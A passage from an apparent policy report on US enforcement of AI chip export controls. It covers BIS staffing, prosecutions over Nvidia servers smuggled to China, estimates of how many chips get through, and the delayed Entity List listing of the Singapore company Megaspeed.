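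Revenue is also a poor measure of success. If new agents deterred violations, fines would fall. The convictions in fiscal 2025 led to 2,668 months of prison, which may deter a smuggler more than a fine but brings in no revenue. An agency that had to justify its budget with fines would do better to pursue large manufacturers that had misread a rule than shell companies that had moved AI servers to China and could not pay. A better reason to hire more agents is that they might keep those servers out of China.

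### Whether money or leadership is the bottleneck

Kessler says that BIS's enforcement officials have more cases and leads than they can handle, and more than their counterparts at similar agencies have. He thinks the unit should be "orders of magnitude larger", but the request would only slightly more than double its size.

The critics say BIS's leaders slow down the agency's existing staff. Several people told Bloomberg that Kessler insists on being able to review and veto nearly every licence, which his predecessors rarely did. BIS processes about 120 applications each working day, so spending three minutes on each would take him six hours a day. The same people said Lutnick often demands the final word. The person who defended BIS denied this account of Lutnick's role and said that tighter control from the top had not caused a backlog.

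The Atlantic also reported that Commerce had moved BIS agents to Lutnick's personal security detail, usually three or four at a time. The department confirmed the temporary assignments and cited an unusually high level of threats against him. Four agents are only about 2% of the total, so the assignments can't explain much of the backlog, but they do take agents from a workforce that the department says is overwhelmed.

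Most of these accounts come from unnamed people, some of whom may resent having lost their jobs. The inspector general's findings are firmer evidence that some of BIS's problems have little to do with money. A 2020 audit found that analysts chose end-use checks inconsistently. BIS agreed to write proper procedures, but its guides covered only how to enter data. When the auditors returned, 111 of the 157 checks they reviewed lacked supporting records in BIS's main system. Writing procedures and filing records cost very little. These failures began before Kessler and Lutnick took over, so the two can't be solely to blame.

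BIS probably needs both more staff and better management. If new agents doubled the number of violations BIS could prove, but its leaders halved the share of cases they let go ahead, the chance of punishment would not change.

### How soon new agents could make a difference

BIS wants to add 370 enforcement positions in one year, after adding 76 in the 11 years to fiscal 2024. The 290 new agents would outnumber the existing ones by about three to two, so the existing agents would have to spend much of their time training them.

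BIS's last emergency expansion was much smaller. In March 2022 Congress gave it $22 million for the Russia controls, and BIS used some of it to create 57 temporary positions. Over the next two years it moved 56 of them into permanent positions that were already vacant, so the bureau did not permanently grow by that many.

BIS aimed to add 100 staff by July 2026, only about enough to replace the 101 it had lost. Commerce told The Atlantic that the number of agents had risen but gave no figures, so the results of this latest recruitment drive are hard to judge.

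If Congress approved the money in April 2027 and BIS needed a year to recruit and train an agent, that agent would start work in the spring of 2028. If the agent's first case took the usual four to five years, it would end in 2032 or 2033. BIS could shorten this by hiring experienced investigators from other agencies and giving them cases already under way. Officers posted overseas could be useful sooner, because a visit to a data centre takes days and can show within the year whether a server is missing.

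## Smuggled Nvidia servers and what prosecutions reveal

Inspecting a data centre or warehouse helps only if the officer can tell a real server from a fake one. US prosecutors say smugglers in Southeast Asia put serial-number labels on dummy servers in December 2025, just before a Commerce Department inspection, because the real servers had already gone to China. The case is the largest of several criminal cases over Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that most AI developers use.

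Much of the detail comes from indictments, which are accusations. A guilty plea establishes what that defendant did but doesn't prove the case against anyone else.

### Hao Global and the relabelled chips

In October 2025, Alan Hao Hsu, a businessman from near Houston, and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty to smuggling. According to the Justice Department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, they and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025. The total was more than 7,000 chips, according to court papers CyberScoop obtained for *As White House moves to send AI chips to China*.

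Hsu pretended to be reselling the chips to customers in the United States, Malaysia and Thailand, and the group falsified shipping papers to hide what the goods were and who would receive them. More than $50 million came from China to pay for the scheme. Hao Global was a shell company with almost no assets, according to KEDT (2025), a Texas public broadcaster, so a fine alone would hardly have deterred it.

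In February 2025 BIS investigators seized a shipment of GPU boards in Atlanta because its paperwork was wrong. An undercover agent watched workers at a New Jersey warehouse replace Nvidia's labels with ones for "SANDKYAN", a nonexistent company. The Justice Department says it seized over $50 million in Nvidia products and cash in the wider investigation.

Prosecutors allege that Fanyue Gong, who owns a New York technology company, directed the relabelling. They also charged Benlin Yuan, who ran the Virginia subsidiary of a Beijing IT company, with helping to organise inspections of the chips and discussing a false story to get detained goods released. Both men have pleaded not guilty, according to The Wire China. Hsu faced up to ten years in prison and was due to be sentenced in February 2026.

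A change in White House policy has complicated the trial in Houston. On the day the Justice Department announced the case, President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China. The judge then ordered prosecutors to hand over White House communications about the new policy, but withdrew the order in June 2026 and delayed the trial, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judge in Nvidia Suit Withdraws Demand for White House Records* (2026).

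In Bloomberg Tax's *Trump's China-Nvidia Dealing Threatens DOJ Chip Smuggling Trial*, Liz Cannon, a former supervisor of export cases at the Justice Department, suggests that prosecutors could call a BIS licensing officer to explain that Trump's remarks did not change the rules in force at the time. That would answer the legal point, but jurors may still hesitate to convict someone of exporting a chip that the President later approved for sale, even if the agents did their work well.

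### A Florida property company with no property deals

In November 2025 prosecutors charged four people with sending Nvidia chips to China through Malaysia and Thailand. The buyer on paper was Janford Realtor, a Tampa company that never took part in a property deal, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025). One of the four, Brian Raymond, allegedly supplied chips through his Alabama electronics company. *Four accused in black-market scheme to smuggle hundreds of Nvidia GPUs* (Gerut, 2025) reports that the company was licensed to sell Nvidia's products.

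The group allegedly used fake contracts and lied about the chips' destination. Prosecutors say it got 400 A100 chips to China in two shipments between October 2024 and January 2025, and received $3.89 million from China. Agents stopped two more shipments, of ten supercomputers containing H100 chips and 50 separate H200 chips. The Justice Department didn't explain in its announcement how the agents found the group.

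### The servers linked to Super Micro

In March 2026 prosecutors charged Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder and board member of the server maker Super Micro; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a broker. According to the Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, they directed a company in Southeast Asia to buy about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. At least $510 million worth allegedly went on to China between late April and mid-May 2025. Prosecutors have not said how much was diverted over the whole period, so the total could be anywhere from $510 million to $2.5 billion.

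The Southeast Asian company allegedly posed as the final user, then had the servers repacked in unmarked boxes. Super Micro's compliance staff held some shipments and ordered audits as the orders grew. *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026) describes how Liaw and Chang allegedly got the holds lifted. Prosecutors accuse Chang of arranging a "friendly" auditor and helping to produce false leases that made it look as if the buyer had enough data-centre space.

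In August 2025 Super Micro's auditors recorded 2,107 servers, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026), but prosecutors say the auditors were looking at dummies. Some of the dummies allegedly reappeared for the Commerce Department's inspection in December. Surveillance cameras recorded Sun and another broker using a hair dryer to loosen and move the labels, and Sun allegedly posed as an assistant at the buyer's law firm during the visit.

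Sun has since pleaded guilty to four conspiracy counts, including conspiracy to obstruct justice, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. His plea agreement, dated 12 November 2026, requires him to testify if prosecutors ask, and his sentencing is due in September 2027. Liaw pleaded not guilty in April 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case* (2026), and is due in court in May 2027. Chang is still at large in Taiwan. Super Micro is not a defendant and says the three men deceived it.

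Sun's plea is strong evidence of a conspiracy, but it doesn't prove Liaw's role. Even if every allegation is true, the inspection came about seven months after the $510 million in servers had left. Those servers were worth more than four times the 2026 budget of BIS's enforcement unit.

### Other cases and an early sentence

In October 2026 agents arrested Greg Lui, the owner of the Californian computer company Earthmade. The Justice Department's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) alleges that he used false paperwork to send over $300 million worth of servers to China. One order was for 27 servers with H100 chips, which cost about $7.6 million and went from Los Angeles to Kuala Lumpur. One of Lui's alleged partners later emailed a Malaysian official that all 27 had gone to China, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent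 $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026).

Some alleged schemes failed before anything shipped. *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) describes three people accused of ordering 750 servers for $170 million in 2023 on behalf of fake buyers in Thailand. One company's compliance checks stopped the deal. Seizure counts would not include this success, and BIS spent nothing on it.

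| Case | Amount | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Hao Global | At least $160 million exported or attempted | Hsu and the company pleaded guilty; Gong and Yuan deny separate charges |
| Janford Realtor | 400 chips exported, two shipments stopped | Alleged in the November 2025 indictment |
| Super Micro servers | $510 million to $2.5 billion diverted | Sun pleaded guilty; Liaw denies the charges; Chang is at large |
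| Earthmade | Over $300 million exported | Alleged in the indictment of Lui, September 2026 |

Criminal cases can move much faster than BIS's civil ones. Hsu pleaded guilty about five months after his last known exports, and the Super Micro indictment came ten months after the May 2025 shipments. In BIS's civil case against Applied Materials, the company paid its fine more than three years after its last violation.

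Punishment may be much lighter than the 20-year maximum, however. *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme* (Clough, 2026) reports that in June 2026 a court in California sentenced a Chinese national to a year and a day in prison for conspiring to export AI chips. One case doesn't establish a pattern, but smugglers will probably give more weight to sentences like this than to the statutory maximum.

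### Why American agents need Singapore, Malaysia and Taiwan

Before November 2026, sellers generally did not need a licence to send these servers to Malaysia or Singapore. The paperwork could therefore look valid when the goods left the United States, and the best evidence of a crime was often in Asia.

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) explains that BIS can fine a foreign reseller on its own, but criminal arrests abroad require an indictment and extradition. To trace chips after a resale, investigators may need the reseller's records and access to its warehouses, which is impractical without the local government's cooperation. The paper also notes that Nvidia and server makers are not liable for a reseller's later diversion unless they had "knowledge" of it, which includes deliberately ignoring warning signs.

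In February 2025 Singapore's prosecutors used its fraud law to charge three men with lying to server suppliers about who would use the equipment. They later put the value of the transactions at $390 million. Singapore does not generally enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, so a fraud charge let it act without adopting the American rules. But such a charge requires proof that someone lied to a supplier, so it would be of little use if the supplier were part of the scheme.

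Malaysia has relied on permits, which its trade ministry began requiring in July 2025 for the export, transshipment or transit of any high-performance AI chip of American origin. This gives Malaysian officers a legal reason to stop a shipment to China even if the original sale was lawful. The requirement won't help much if smugglers label the chips as ordinary computer parts and nobody inspects the boxes.

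Taiwanese prosecutors in the port city of Keelung also indicted nine people in August 2026, alleging that 74 of 130 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips had reached China, according to EconoTimes. The B300 is newer than any of the chips named in the American cases above. Taiwan's cooperation matters particularly in the Super Micro case, because Chang lives there and the United States has no extradition treaty with Taiwan.

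These governments also have reasons to avoid strict checks. Their ports and data centres earn money from the trade in servers, and the checks would slow down lawful customers too. American agents therefore depend on these governments' political will as well as their own government's.

### Estimates of how much gets through

The best-known estimate comes from a 2025 CNAS report by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*. They estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because nobody counts smuggled chips, so they inferred the number from indirect evidence such as press reports.

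The Financial Times estimated from sales contracts, company filings and interviews that at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia processors reached China in the three months after the United States tightened its controls in spring 2025. Senators Jim Banks and Elizabeth Warren cite this figure in a March 2026 letter published by the Senate Banking Committee. If the Super Micro allegations are true, one group moved about half that amount in a few weeks of roughly the same period, so the $1 billion is best read as a minimum.

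The senators also mention that Malaysia's GPU imports rose by more than 3,000% in one year. This is weak evidence of smuggling, because Malaysia was building many real data centres at the time.

C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group that investigates illicit networks, counted individual cases instead. It searched Southeast Asian trade data and found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. It also searched six months of Chinese government records and found that universities and research institutions had bought at least 56 restricted chips for $1.7 million. It separately examined who owns Megaspeed, a large Singaporean importer, but did not count the company's imports as diverted.

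C4ADS says its figures almost certainly understate the problem, because it counted only chips named in the records. The criminal cases suggest that the understatement is enormous. The 50 shipments C4ADS found were worth $268,000 each on average, slightly less than one of Lui's H100 servers. Their total value was under 2% of what prosecutors say Hsu, Lui and the Super Micro defendants moved or tried to move. A smuggler who describes GPUs as generic computer parts won't appear in a search for Nvidia chips. The C4ADS study is good evidence about routes and buyers, but not about how much is smuggled.

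### What share the authorities catch

Converting the charges into chips allows a rough comparison. Lui's 27 servers cost about $281,000 each, or $35,000 per chip if each server held the usual eight. At that price, the Super Micro and Earthmade cases together involve about 23,000 chips if only $510 million worth of Super Micro servers reached China, and about 80,000 if all $2.5 billion worth did. Adding Hsu's 7,000 chips and the 400 from Florida brings the total to roughly 30,000 to 87,000. The true number may be lower, because newer chips cost more and some of Hsu's exports were only attempted.

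The cases mostly cover 2024 and 2025. If smuggling in both years matched the rate CNAS estimated for 2024, and the upper end of that estimate, "several hundred thousand", means 300,000, the total would be between 20,000 and 600,000 chips, with a middle estimate of 280,000.

| Chips smuggled over two years | Share in criminal charges | Share seized |
|---|---|---|
| 600,000 | 5% to 15% | 0.4% |
| 280,000 | 11% to 31% | 0.8% |
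| 30,000 | Up to 100% | 8% |

The last row uses 30,000 because, if the charges are true, the total can't be smaller than the amount in them. That would rule out the bottom of the CNAS range, at least as an average for the two years.

The seizure column counts the $50 million seized in the Houston investigation as if it were all chips at Hsu's average price of about $23,000, or roughly 2,200 chips. It adds about 130 from the shipments stopped in the Florida case. Some of the $50 million was cash, which makes the estimate too high, but agents may also have made seizures they haven't announced.

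The authorities have brought charges over somewhere between 5% and nearly all of the smuggled chips, and have seized between about 0.4% and 8% of them. Both ranges span a factor of about twenty, which is too wide to support a precise claim about detection, but they suggest that agents usually arrive after the chips have gone.

The share of chips seized does not measure a smuggler's own risk, because someone who gets nineteen of twenty shipments through can still go to prison for the twentieth. The risk therefore grows with repeated smuggling, especially when agents can search phones. In another California case, according to the Justice Department, agents searched the phones of two people from ALX Solutions and found messages about sending chips through Malaysia.

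### What prices in China suggest about the risk

The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that a rack of eight B200 chips sold in China for up to $489,000, about 50% above the average American price. As with Russia's imports, part of this markup may compensate sellers for risk.

Suppose a smuggler buys servers for $1 million and can sell them for $1.5 million. If the only risk is losing the goods, the smuggler breaks even when one shipment in three fails. If being caught also means a $2 million fine, the break-even failure rate falls to about 14%. Transport, brokers and false papers also cost money, so the risk smugglers expect is probably lower than these figures. A high premium could also mean that chips are scarce.

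The Chinese universities, however, paid about $30,000 each for their 56 chips, less than the $35,000 per chip that Lui allegedly paid in the United States for complete servers. But they bought the chips as part of larger contracts, and some may have been older models, so the lower price doesn't show that the premium had disappeared.

Messages between the alleged smugglers suggest they expected high profits. According to Gerut, one of the three people in the $170 million case described the business as "lucrative" and wrote of making millions per order. Another told him to delete any mention of China because it would attract the US government's attention. They apparently responded to the risk by hiding what they were doing rather than stopping.

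### Nvidia's position

Prosecutors now allege that $510 million worth of Super Micro servers went to China in the weeks just before Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in May 2025 that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". Singapore had already charged three people when he spoke. Huang pointed out that Nvidia's newest systems weighed nearly two tons, and said that customers watched themselves carefully because they wanted to keep buying.

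The point about weight applies to Nvidia's largest systems, but most of the American cases involve smaller servers or individual chips, which are easy to put in unmarked boxes. Senators Banks and Warren asked the Commerce Department to determine whether Nvidia's assurances had misled officials and influenced licensing decisions.

More recently, after Lui's arrest, Nvidia called smuggling "a losing proposition", according to NDTV Profit's *Man Charged With Illegally Shipping Nvidia Chips To China*, and said its work with law enforcement had led to prosecutions. It also says it provides no service or support for diverted systems. That should reduce what Chinese buyers will pay, particularly for large systems that are hard to run without help. But if buyers were still paying a 50% premium in 2025, the lack of support had not deterred them.

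Nvidia has a commercial interest in playing down diversion, because evidence of it strengthens the case for tighter controls on its sales. On 30 November 2026 the company said it would appoint a compliance officer who would report to Huang and the board. Super Micro's experience suggests the officer will need the power to keep a shipment on hold when a senior salesperson wants it released.

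## The Megaspeed investigation, 2024 to 2026

Megaspeed, a cloud-computing company in Singapore, bought more Nvidia hardware than any of the groups that US prosecutors have charged with smuggling. The Commerce Department began investigating it in 2024 for possible export violations but did not put it on the Entity List until 23 November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) listed the company because of a risk that it would divert chips, without finding that it had done so. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and prosecutors had not charged it by late November.

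### A $4.6 billion customer

Megaspeed and its affiliates imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between the company's founding in 2023 and November 2025, according to Bloomberg figures repeated in Head Topics' *Megaspeed Blacklisted by US for Nvidia Chip Diversion Suspicions*. No other company in Southeast Asia bought as much. C4ADS gives the same total but counts from 2022.

At the $35,000 per chip that Greg Lui allegedly paid, $4.6 billion would buy about 131,000 chips, close to the CNAS median estimate of 140,000 for all AI chips smuggled into China in 2024. The $4.6 billion probably bought fewer, because newer chips cost more. Nobody has shown publicly that Megaspeed's chips went to China, but any estimate of how many chips reach China despite export controls depends heavily on whether Megaspeed's did.

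In October 2025 Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to investigate Megaspeed. The department had already been investigating the company since 2024. Cotton's letter (Senator Cotton's office, 2025) drew on a New York Times report and described near-empty offices in Singapore and Malaysia, and a Malaysian data centre where American officials had found controlled chips still in their boxes. Those chips had not reached China by the time of the visit, but a data centre earns nothing from chips it hasn't installed, so the boxes were also a warning sign. Cotton also wrote that Megaspeed had accounted for nearly 2% of its American supplier's worldwide data-centre sales in 2024, which for Nvidia would be around $2 billion.

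According to *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026), Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, borrowed money in 2024 from Apex Enterprise Solutions, the Singapore subsidiary of the Chinese technology company Alibaba, and pledged its entire business as collateral. Speedmatrix had assets of about $2.14 billion at the end of that year. The loan could weaken the threat of a fine, though it isn't evidence of smuggling. A lender with collateral normally gets paid before other creditors, so Alibaba might have the first claim on Speedmatrix's servers if the company ever owed BIS a large sum.

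### From the first suspicion to the listing

Most of the known timeline comes from a joint statement that the Commerce and Justice departments issued on 16 November 2026 (Department of Justice, 2026).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2024 | Commerce opens an inquiry after its monitoring picks up suspicious activity |
| May 2025 | Commerce investigators ask Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed |
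| June 2025 | Nvidia puts Megaspeed on its "no sell" list |
| June 2025 | BIS agents and Singaporean police inspect Megaspeed's site and interview its chief executive |
| Later in 2025 | Justice takes the lead in a criminal investigation |
| 13 November 2026 | The Treasury Secretary complains publicly that Commerce has not listed Megaspeed |
| 23 November 2026 | BIS files the rule that puts Megaspeed on the Entity List |

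The listing came 23 to 35 months after the inquiry opened, depending on the opening month, which the departments did not disclose. They also cited 17 people charged in six chip-smuggling investigations under President Trump, but did not identify any of them as a Megaspeed defendant.

BIS noticed Megaspeed early, so poor detection doesn't explain the delay. A shortage of agents may help explain why nobody asked Nvidia for its records until May 2025, but it is a weaker explanation for the 17 months between the site visit and the listing, because a listing needs a committee vote and a short notice rather than years of casework.

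The legal standard for listing a company is also low. The government needs only reasonable cause, based on specific facts, to believe that the company poses a significant risk of acting against US security or foreign policy interests, as the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) explained when it added other companies in October 2025. BIS relied on this kind of risk when it listed Megaspeed and did not specify the chips involved or their intended recipients, according to The Straits Times' *Three Malaysia-based entities among seven in S-E Asia on US trade blacklist*. Unless BIS had learned something important in the meantime, it could probably have listed Megaspeed in 2025.

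BIS might have waited to avoid alerting Megaspeed, but the company knew about the inquiry once agents had interviewed its chief executive. A listing could also complicate a prosecution by revealing what the government knows. EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026) reports that Justice asked Commerce to pause its inquiry. Yet BIS eventually acted while the criminal investigation was still open.

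Accounts of the case's transfer to the Justice Department differ. In August 2025 Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, contacted the Commerce investigators after they had declined a meeting. He said that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, had led him to believe Nvidia could speak with them, according to RedState's *Commerce Praises Lutnick While Dodging the Biggest Question in the Nvidia Scandal* (2026). The New York Times reported that this contact led to the transfer. Commerce officials say the department's leadership neither told investigators to share information with Nvidia nor interfered in their work, according to *Megaspeed案 美轉刑事調查* (黃, 2026). A supplier that has to hand over records has ordinary reasons to talk to investigators, so the contact alone doesn't prove improper pressure. House Democrats are investigating whether Nvidia influenced the department.

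Singapore's authorities held the passport of Megaspeed's former chief executive for eight months while they sought American help in tracing server shipments, but two people familiar with the case told reporters that Washington had cooperated little. She is now in China, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban*. This time the United States seems to have been the one that helped too little, and both countries may have lost an important witness as a result.

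### What Megaspeed could buy and rent out meanwhile

Until November 2026, the only ban aimed specifically at Megaspeed was Nvidia's. It began in June 2025 according to the joint statement, but in August according to VOA. Cotton's letter says Megaspeed itself stopped ordering from Nvidia that summer, after Malaysia and Singapore began cracking down on smuggling.

Chris McGuire, who worked on export controls at President Biden's National Security Council, says that Megaspeed kept buying chips after Nvidia's ban. He has also asked whether the ban covered subsidiaries such as Speedmatrix. These accounts are compatible if Nvidia made its decision in June, earlier orders arrived until August, and Megaspeed then bought from other sellers. Nvidia's ban didn't legally bind a reseller with servers in stock, as an Entity List entry would have.

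The legality of Megaspeed's purchases depends partly on who owns the company. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes a general licence requirement for Singapore and Malaysia, but it came too late to cover the purchases. However, BIS says that sales to a company with a Chinese parent already needed a licence. C4ADS found that Megaspeed's owners may have ties to China but did not establish who controls the company. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) also describes an 18-month gap in which Chinese firms may have been able to buy advanced chips without licences, although Trump administration officials dispute whether the gap existed.

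If Megaspeed's ultimate parent is Chinese, sellers may have broken the rules even if every server stayed in Malaysia. If the parent isn't Chinese, most of the purchases were probably lawful, and prosecutors would have to prove that chips later went to a forbidden user or that someone lied to obtain them.

Megaspeed could also serve Chinese customers without smuggling chips. It could install servers in Malaysia and let a Chinese company train an AI model on them over the internet. This was generally lawful, because the controls covered shipments of chips, not the rental of their processing power. Senator Maria Cantwell cited reports that Alibaba and ByteDance had trained models on Nvidia chips in overseas data centres, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*. Radar Digital's *US adds Alibaba unit and Megaspeed to Entity List* (2026) mentions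 billion-dollar prepayments for computing rentals in its account of the links between Alibaba and Megaspeed. Proof that Chinese companies had used Megaspeed's chips would therefore not prove diversion. A rule in force since 19 November restricts supplies to data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to such companies.

*US blacklists Megaspeed* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that the listing doesn't switch off the servers Megaspeed already has, although it makes spare parts and updates harder to obtain. If an AI server stays useful for five years, the 17 months after the site visit were more than a quarter of its useful life. Malaysia may do more about the existing servers. The day after the listing, its trade ministry said it would advise data-centre operators not to provide space, infrastructure or services to the listed companies. If operators follow this advice, it could take the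 servers out of use, because they need a building and a power supply.

### The Treasury's complaint

On 13 November 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that four agencies had agreed for months that Megaspeed should be on the Entity List, "but Commerce has the pen". According to Townhall's *Megaspeed Finally Put on Commerce Blacklist* (2026), the four were the Treasury, the State Department, the War Department (the administration's name for Defense) and the US Trade Representative. Axios reported that Bessent had confronted Lutnick at a White House meeting, but Commerce denies this. Trump later backed Lutnick.

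Bessent's explanation is incomplete, because a majority of the End-User Review Committee can add a name even if Commerce objects. State, Defense and the Treasury would have had three of the five votes if the Treasury was taking part. Without the Treasury, State and Defense would have needed the Energy Department's vote or an appeal to a higher board. The Trade Representative has no seat. No agency has announced that it forced a vote, so the other agencies may have been unwilling to overrule Commerce, or Commerce may have delayed the paperwork after they agreed. Senator Pete Ricketts proposed a bill to require a decision on Megaspeed within 30 days, which is already the deadline under the committee's rules.

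Other companies besides Megaspeed also escaped listing. BIS had added no one to the Entity List since October 2025, and Reuters reported that the administration had held off listing more than 100 companies flagged as security risks while it tried to avoid raising tensions with China. CSIS's *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008* (2026) warns that such a list loses value when it stops growing, because smuggling networks keep moving to new intermediaries. If Megaspeed stayed off the list for diplomatic reasons, having more enforcement agents would not have got it listed sooner.

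BIS acted ten days after Bessent's interview. This timing suggests it had been waiting for a political decision rather than more evidence, although it might have been preparing the listing before he spoke.

### The missing Footnote 4

The rule, Federal Register document 2026-23999, names seven companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, including Speedmatrix and Alibaba's subsidiary Apex. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) will by default refuse any licence to supply them, according to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026). BIS named affiliates individually because its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) suspends a broader rule on affiliates until 10 January 2027. A Commerce official said all seven companies had links to Megaspeed. Alibaba calls Apex's listing a mistake, says Apex has never diverted restricted chips,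 and plans to challenge the decision.

McGuire noticed that BIS had left out a label called Footnote 4. An ordinary Entity List entry covers only items already subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Footnote 4 extends the entry to more foreign-made goods by applying a special version of the foreign direct product rule to the listed company.

McGuire argued that the listing had "ZERO effect" on Megaspeed's access to Nvidia's chips because factories in Taiwan make them (Raw Story, *'Zero effect!' Expert spots critical flaw in Trump admin's toothless chips crackdown*, 2026). He said BIS had applied the footnote to every other Chinese company it listed over access to AI chips. He thought BIS had either made a drafting error or weakened the listing on purpose.

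Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* sets out the reply that a separate foreign direct product rule already makes the most powerful AI chips subject to the EAR anywhere in the world. Megaspeed's entry covers everything subject to the EAR, so it covers those chips too, even when they come from Taiwan. A BIS spokesman also said that exporting any advanced AI chip to Megaspeed is now unlawful, wherever the chip was made.

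BIS seems to be right about the chips that matter most, because it kept the worldwide rule when it amended its controls on 19 November. As McGuire acknowledges, the listing also adds to the new country-wide licence requirement, because BIS will now presume that it should refuse a sale to Megaspeed. But McGuire's objection may still hold for weaker AI chips, networking chips and other foreign-made hardware, some of which Megaspeed could use to maintain or extend its data centres. The omission also leaves the ban dependent on another rule, and if BIS narrowed that rule, Megaspeed might be able to buy Taiwanese-made chips again.

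Few sellers are likely to test the point after Seagate's $300 million fine for misreading a similar rule.

### Whether Nvidia expected enforcement

Nvidia banned Megaspeed in the month after investigators asked for its sales records. The departments did not give Nvidia's reasons, but if the request prompted the ban, it probably took fewer resources than any other effective step in the inquiry. Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026) tells chip companies to expect similar requests covering indirect sales, and warns that a supplier may drop a customer before the government lists it. A large manufacturer can therefore respond to the threat of a penalty long before anyone imposes one.

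Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that he had learned of government investigations into Megaspeed "sometime in 2024". He could not recall when he found out that Teter had banned the company, according to Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony*. In November 2025, five months after the ban, Huang had said publicly that Nvidia had found "no diversion" of its chips to China. At the hearing he defended the remark by saying that Nvidia's investigations had not led it to believe Megaspeed was diverting chips. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that he now accepts that smugglers are getting computers with Nvidia's chips into China.

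In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang said he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought was diverting them. That doesn't settle the legal question, because being aware that diversion is highly probable can count as knowledge. Members of two House committees, which questioned Huang and Teter earlier that week, doubted that Nvidia had looked hard enough. Brian Mast, the Republican who chairs the Foreign Affairs Committee, said Nvidia probably had controls suited to a maker of video-game chips, according to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026).

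Nvidia's biggest changes came only after the case became a public scandal in November 2026. The company created the posts of chief compliance officer and vice president of global intelligence, and appointed a board committee to oversee national security and export controls. According to Eastland, Nvidia will also require some cloud companies outside the United States to use its software for locating chips. Dille (2026) reports in *Nvidia announces expanded export control and national security programs* that the company announced its expanded programme three days before the Senate hearing. Public exposure and pressure from Congress seem to have influenced senior management more than the inquiry BIS had opened two years earlier.

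The President's involvement may have the opposite effect. Huang resigned on 12 November over undisclosed ties to a former Megaspeed executive. Trump assured the directors that Huang's return posed no threat to national security. Huang told senators that Trump also called him twice while he was out of the job, and that Vice President JD Vance offered to make officials available to reassure the board. On 22 November, Bessent said that the administration was still waiting for Nvidia to explain its compliance practices. The board reinstated Huang the next day, hours before Commerce released the listing.

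Trump's assurance was about Huang and did not protect Nvidia from a penalty. There is also no public evidence that Trump has interfered in the criminal investigation. Global Times' *Nvidia CEO says company's responsibility is to 'comply fully' with US policy* (2026) reports that on the day of the hearing he wrote that Congress should be tough but end its inquiry "if nothing is found". Still, he has called Huang's leadership essential to American prosperity, and he reversed the ban on ZTE in 2018. Managers at other large chip companies could reasonably expect him to resist any punishment that seriously harmed Nvidia.

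Congress is harder for Nvidia to ignore than it was for ZTE, because the President's own party is leading much of the criticism. Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Banking Committee, said he would demand that Nvidia preserve all its records on the matter (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). On the same day, he agreed to attach three bills on chip exports to the annual defence legislation. His committee has also authorised a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Lutnick if he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December, when senators could ask him why Megaspeed stayed off the list for so long.

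## The Affiliates Rule and other controls suspended in trade talks

The Affiliates Rule automatically extended restrictions on a listed company to the foreign companies it owned, so it might have covered Megaspeed's subsidiary Speedmatrix without a separate listing. It lasted six weeks from September 2025, until the United States suspended it in a trade truce with China. In return, China suspended new limits on exports of rare earths, metals that American makers of weapons, cars and chips need. Around the same time, BIS stopped adding companies to the Entity List, and President Trump decided to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China.

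### A listed parent with an unlisted subsidiary

Before the Affiliates Rule, BIS applied a "legally distinct" test. An Entity List entry covered a listed company's branches in the same country, even if they used another name, because they were legally part of the company. It did not cover legally separate subsidiaries, so anyone could sell to them as if their parent were not on the list, unless some other control applied.

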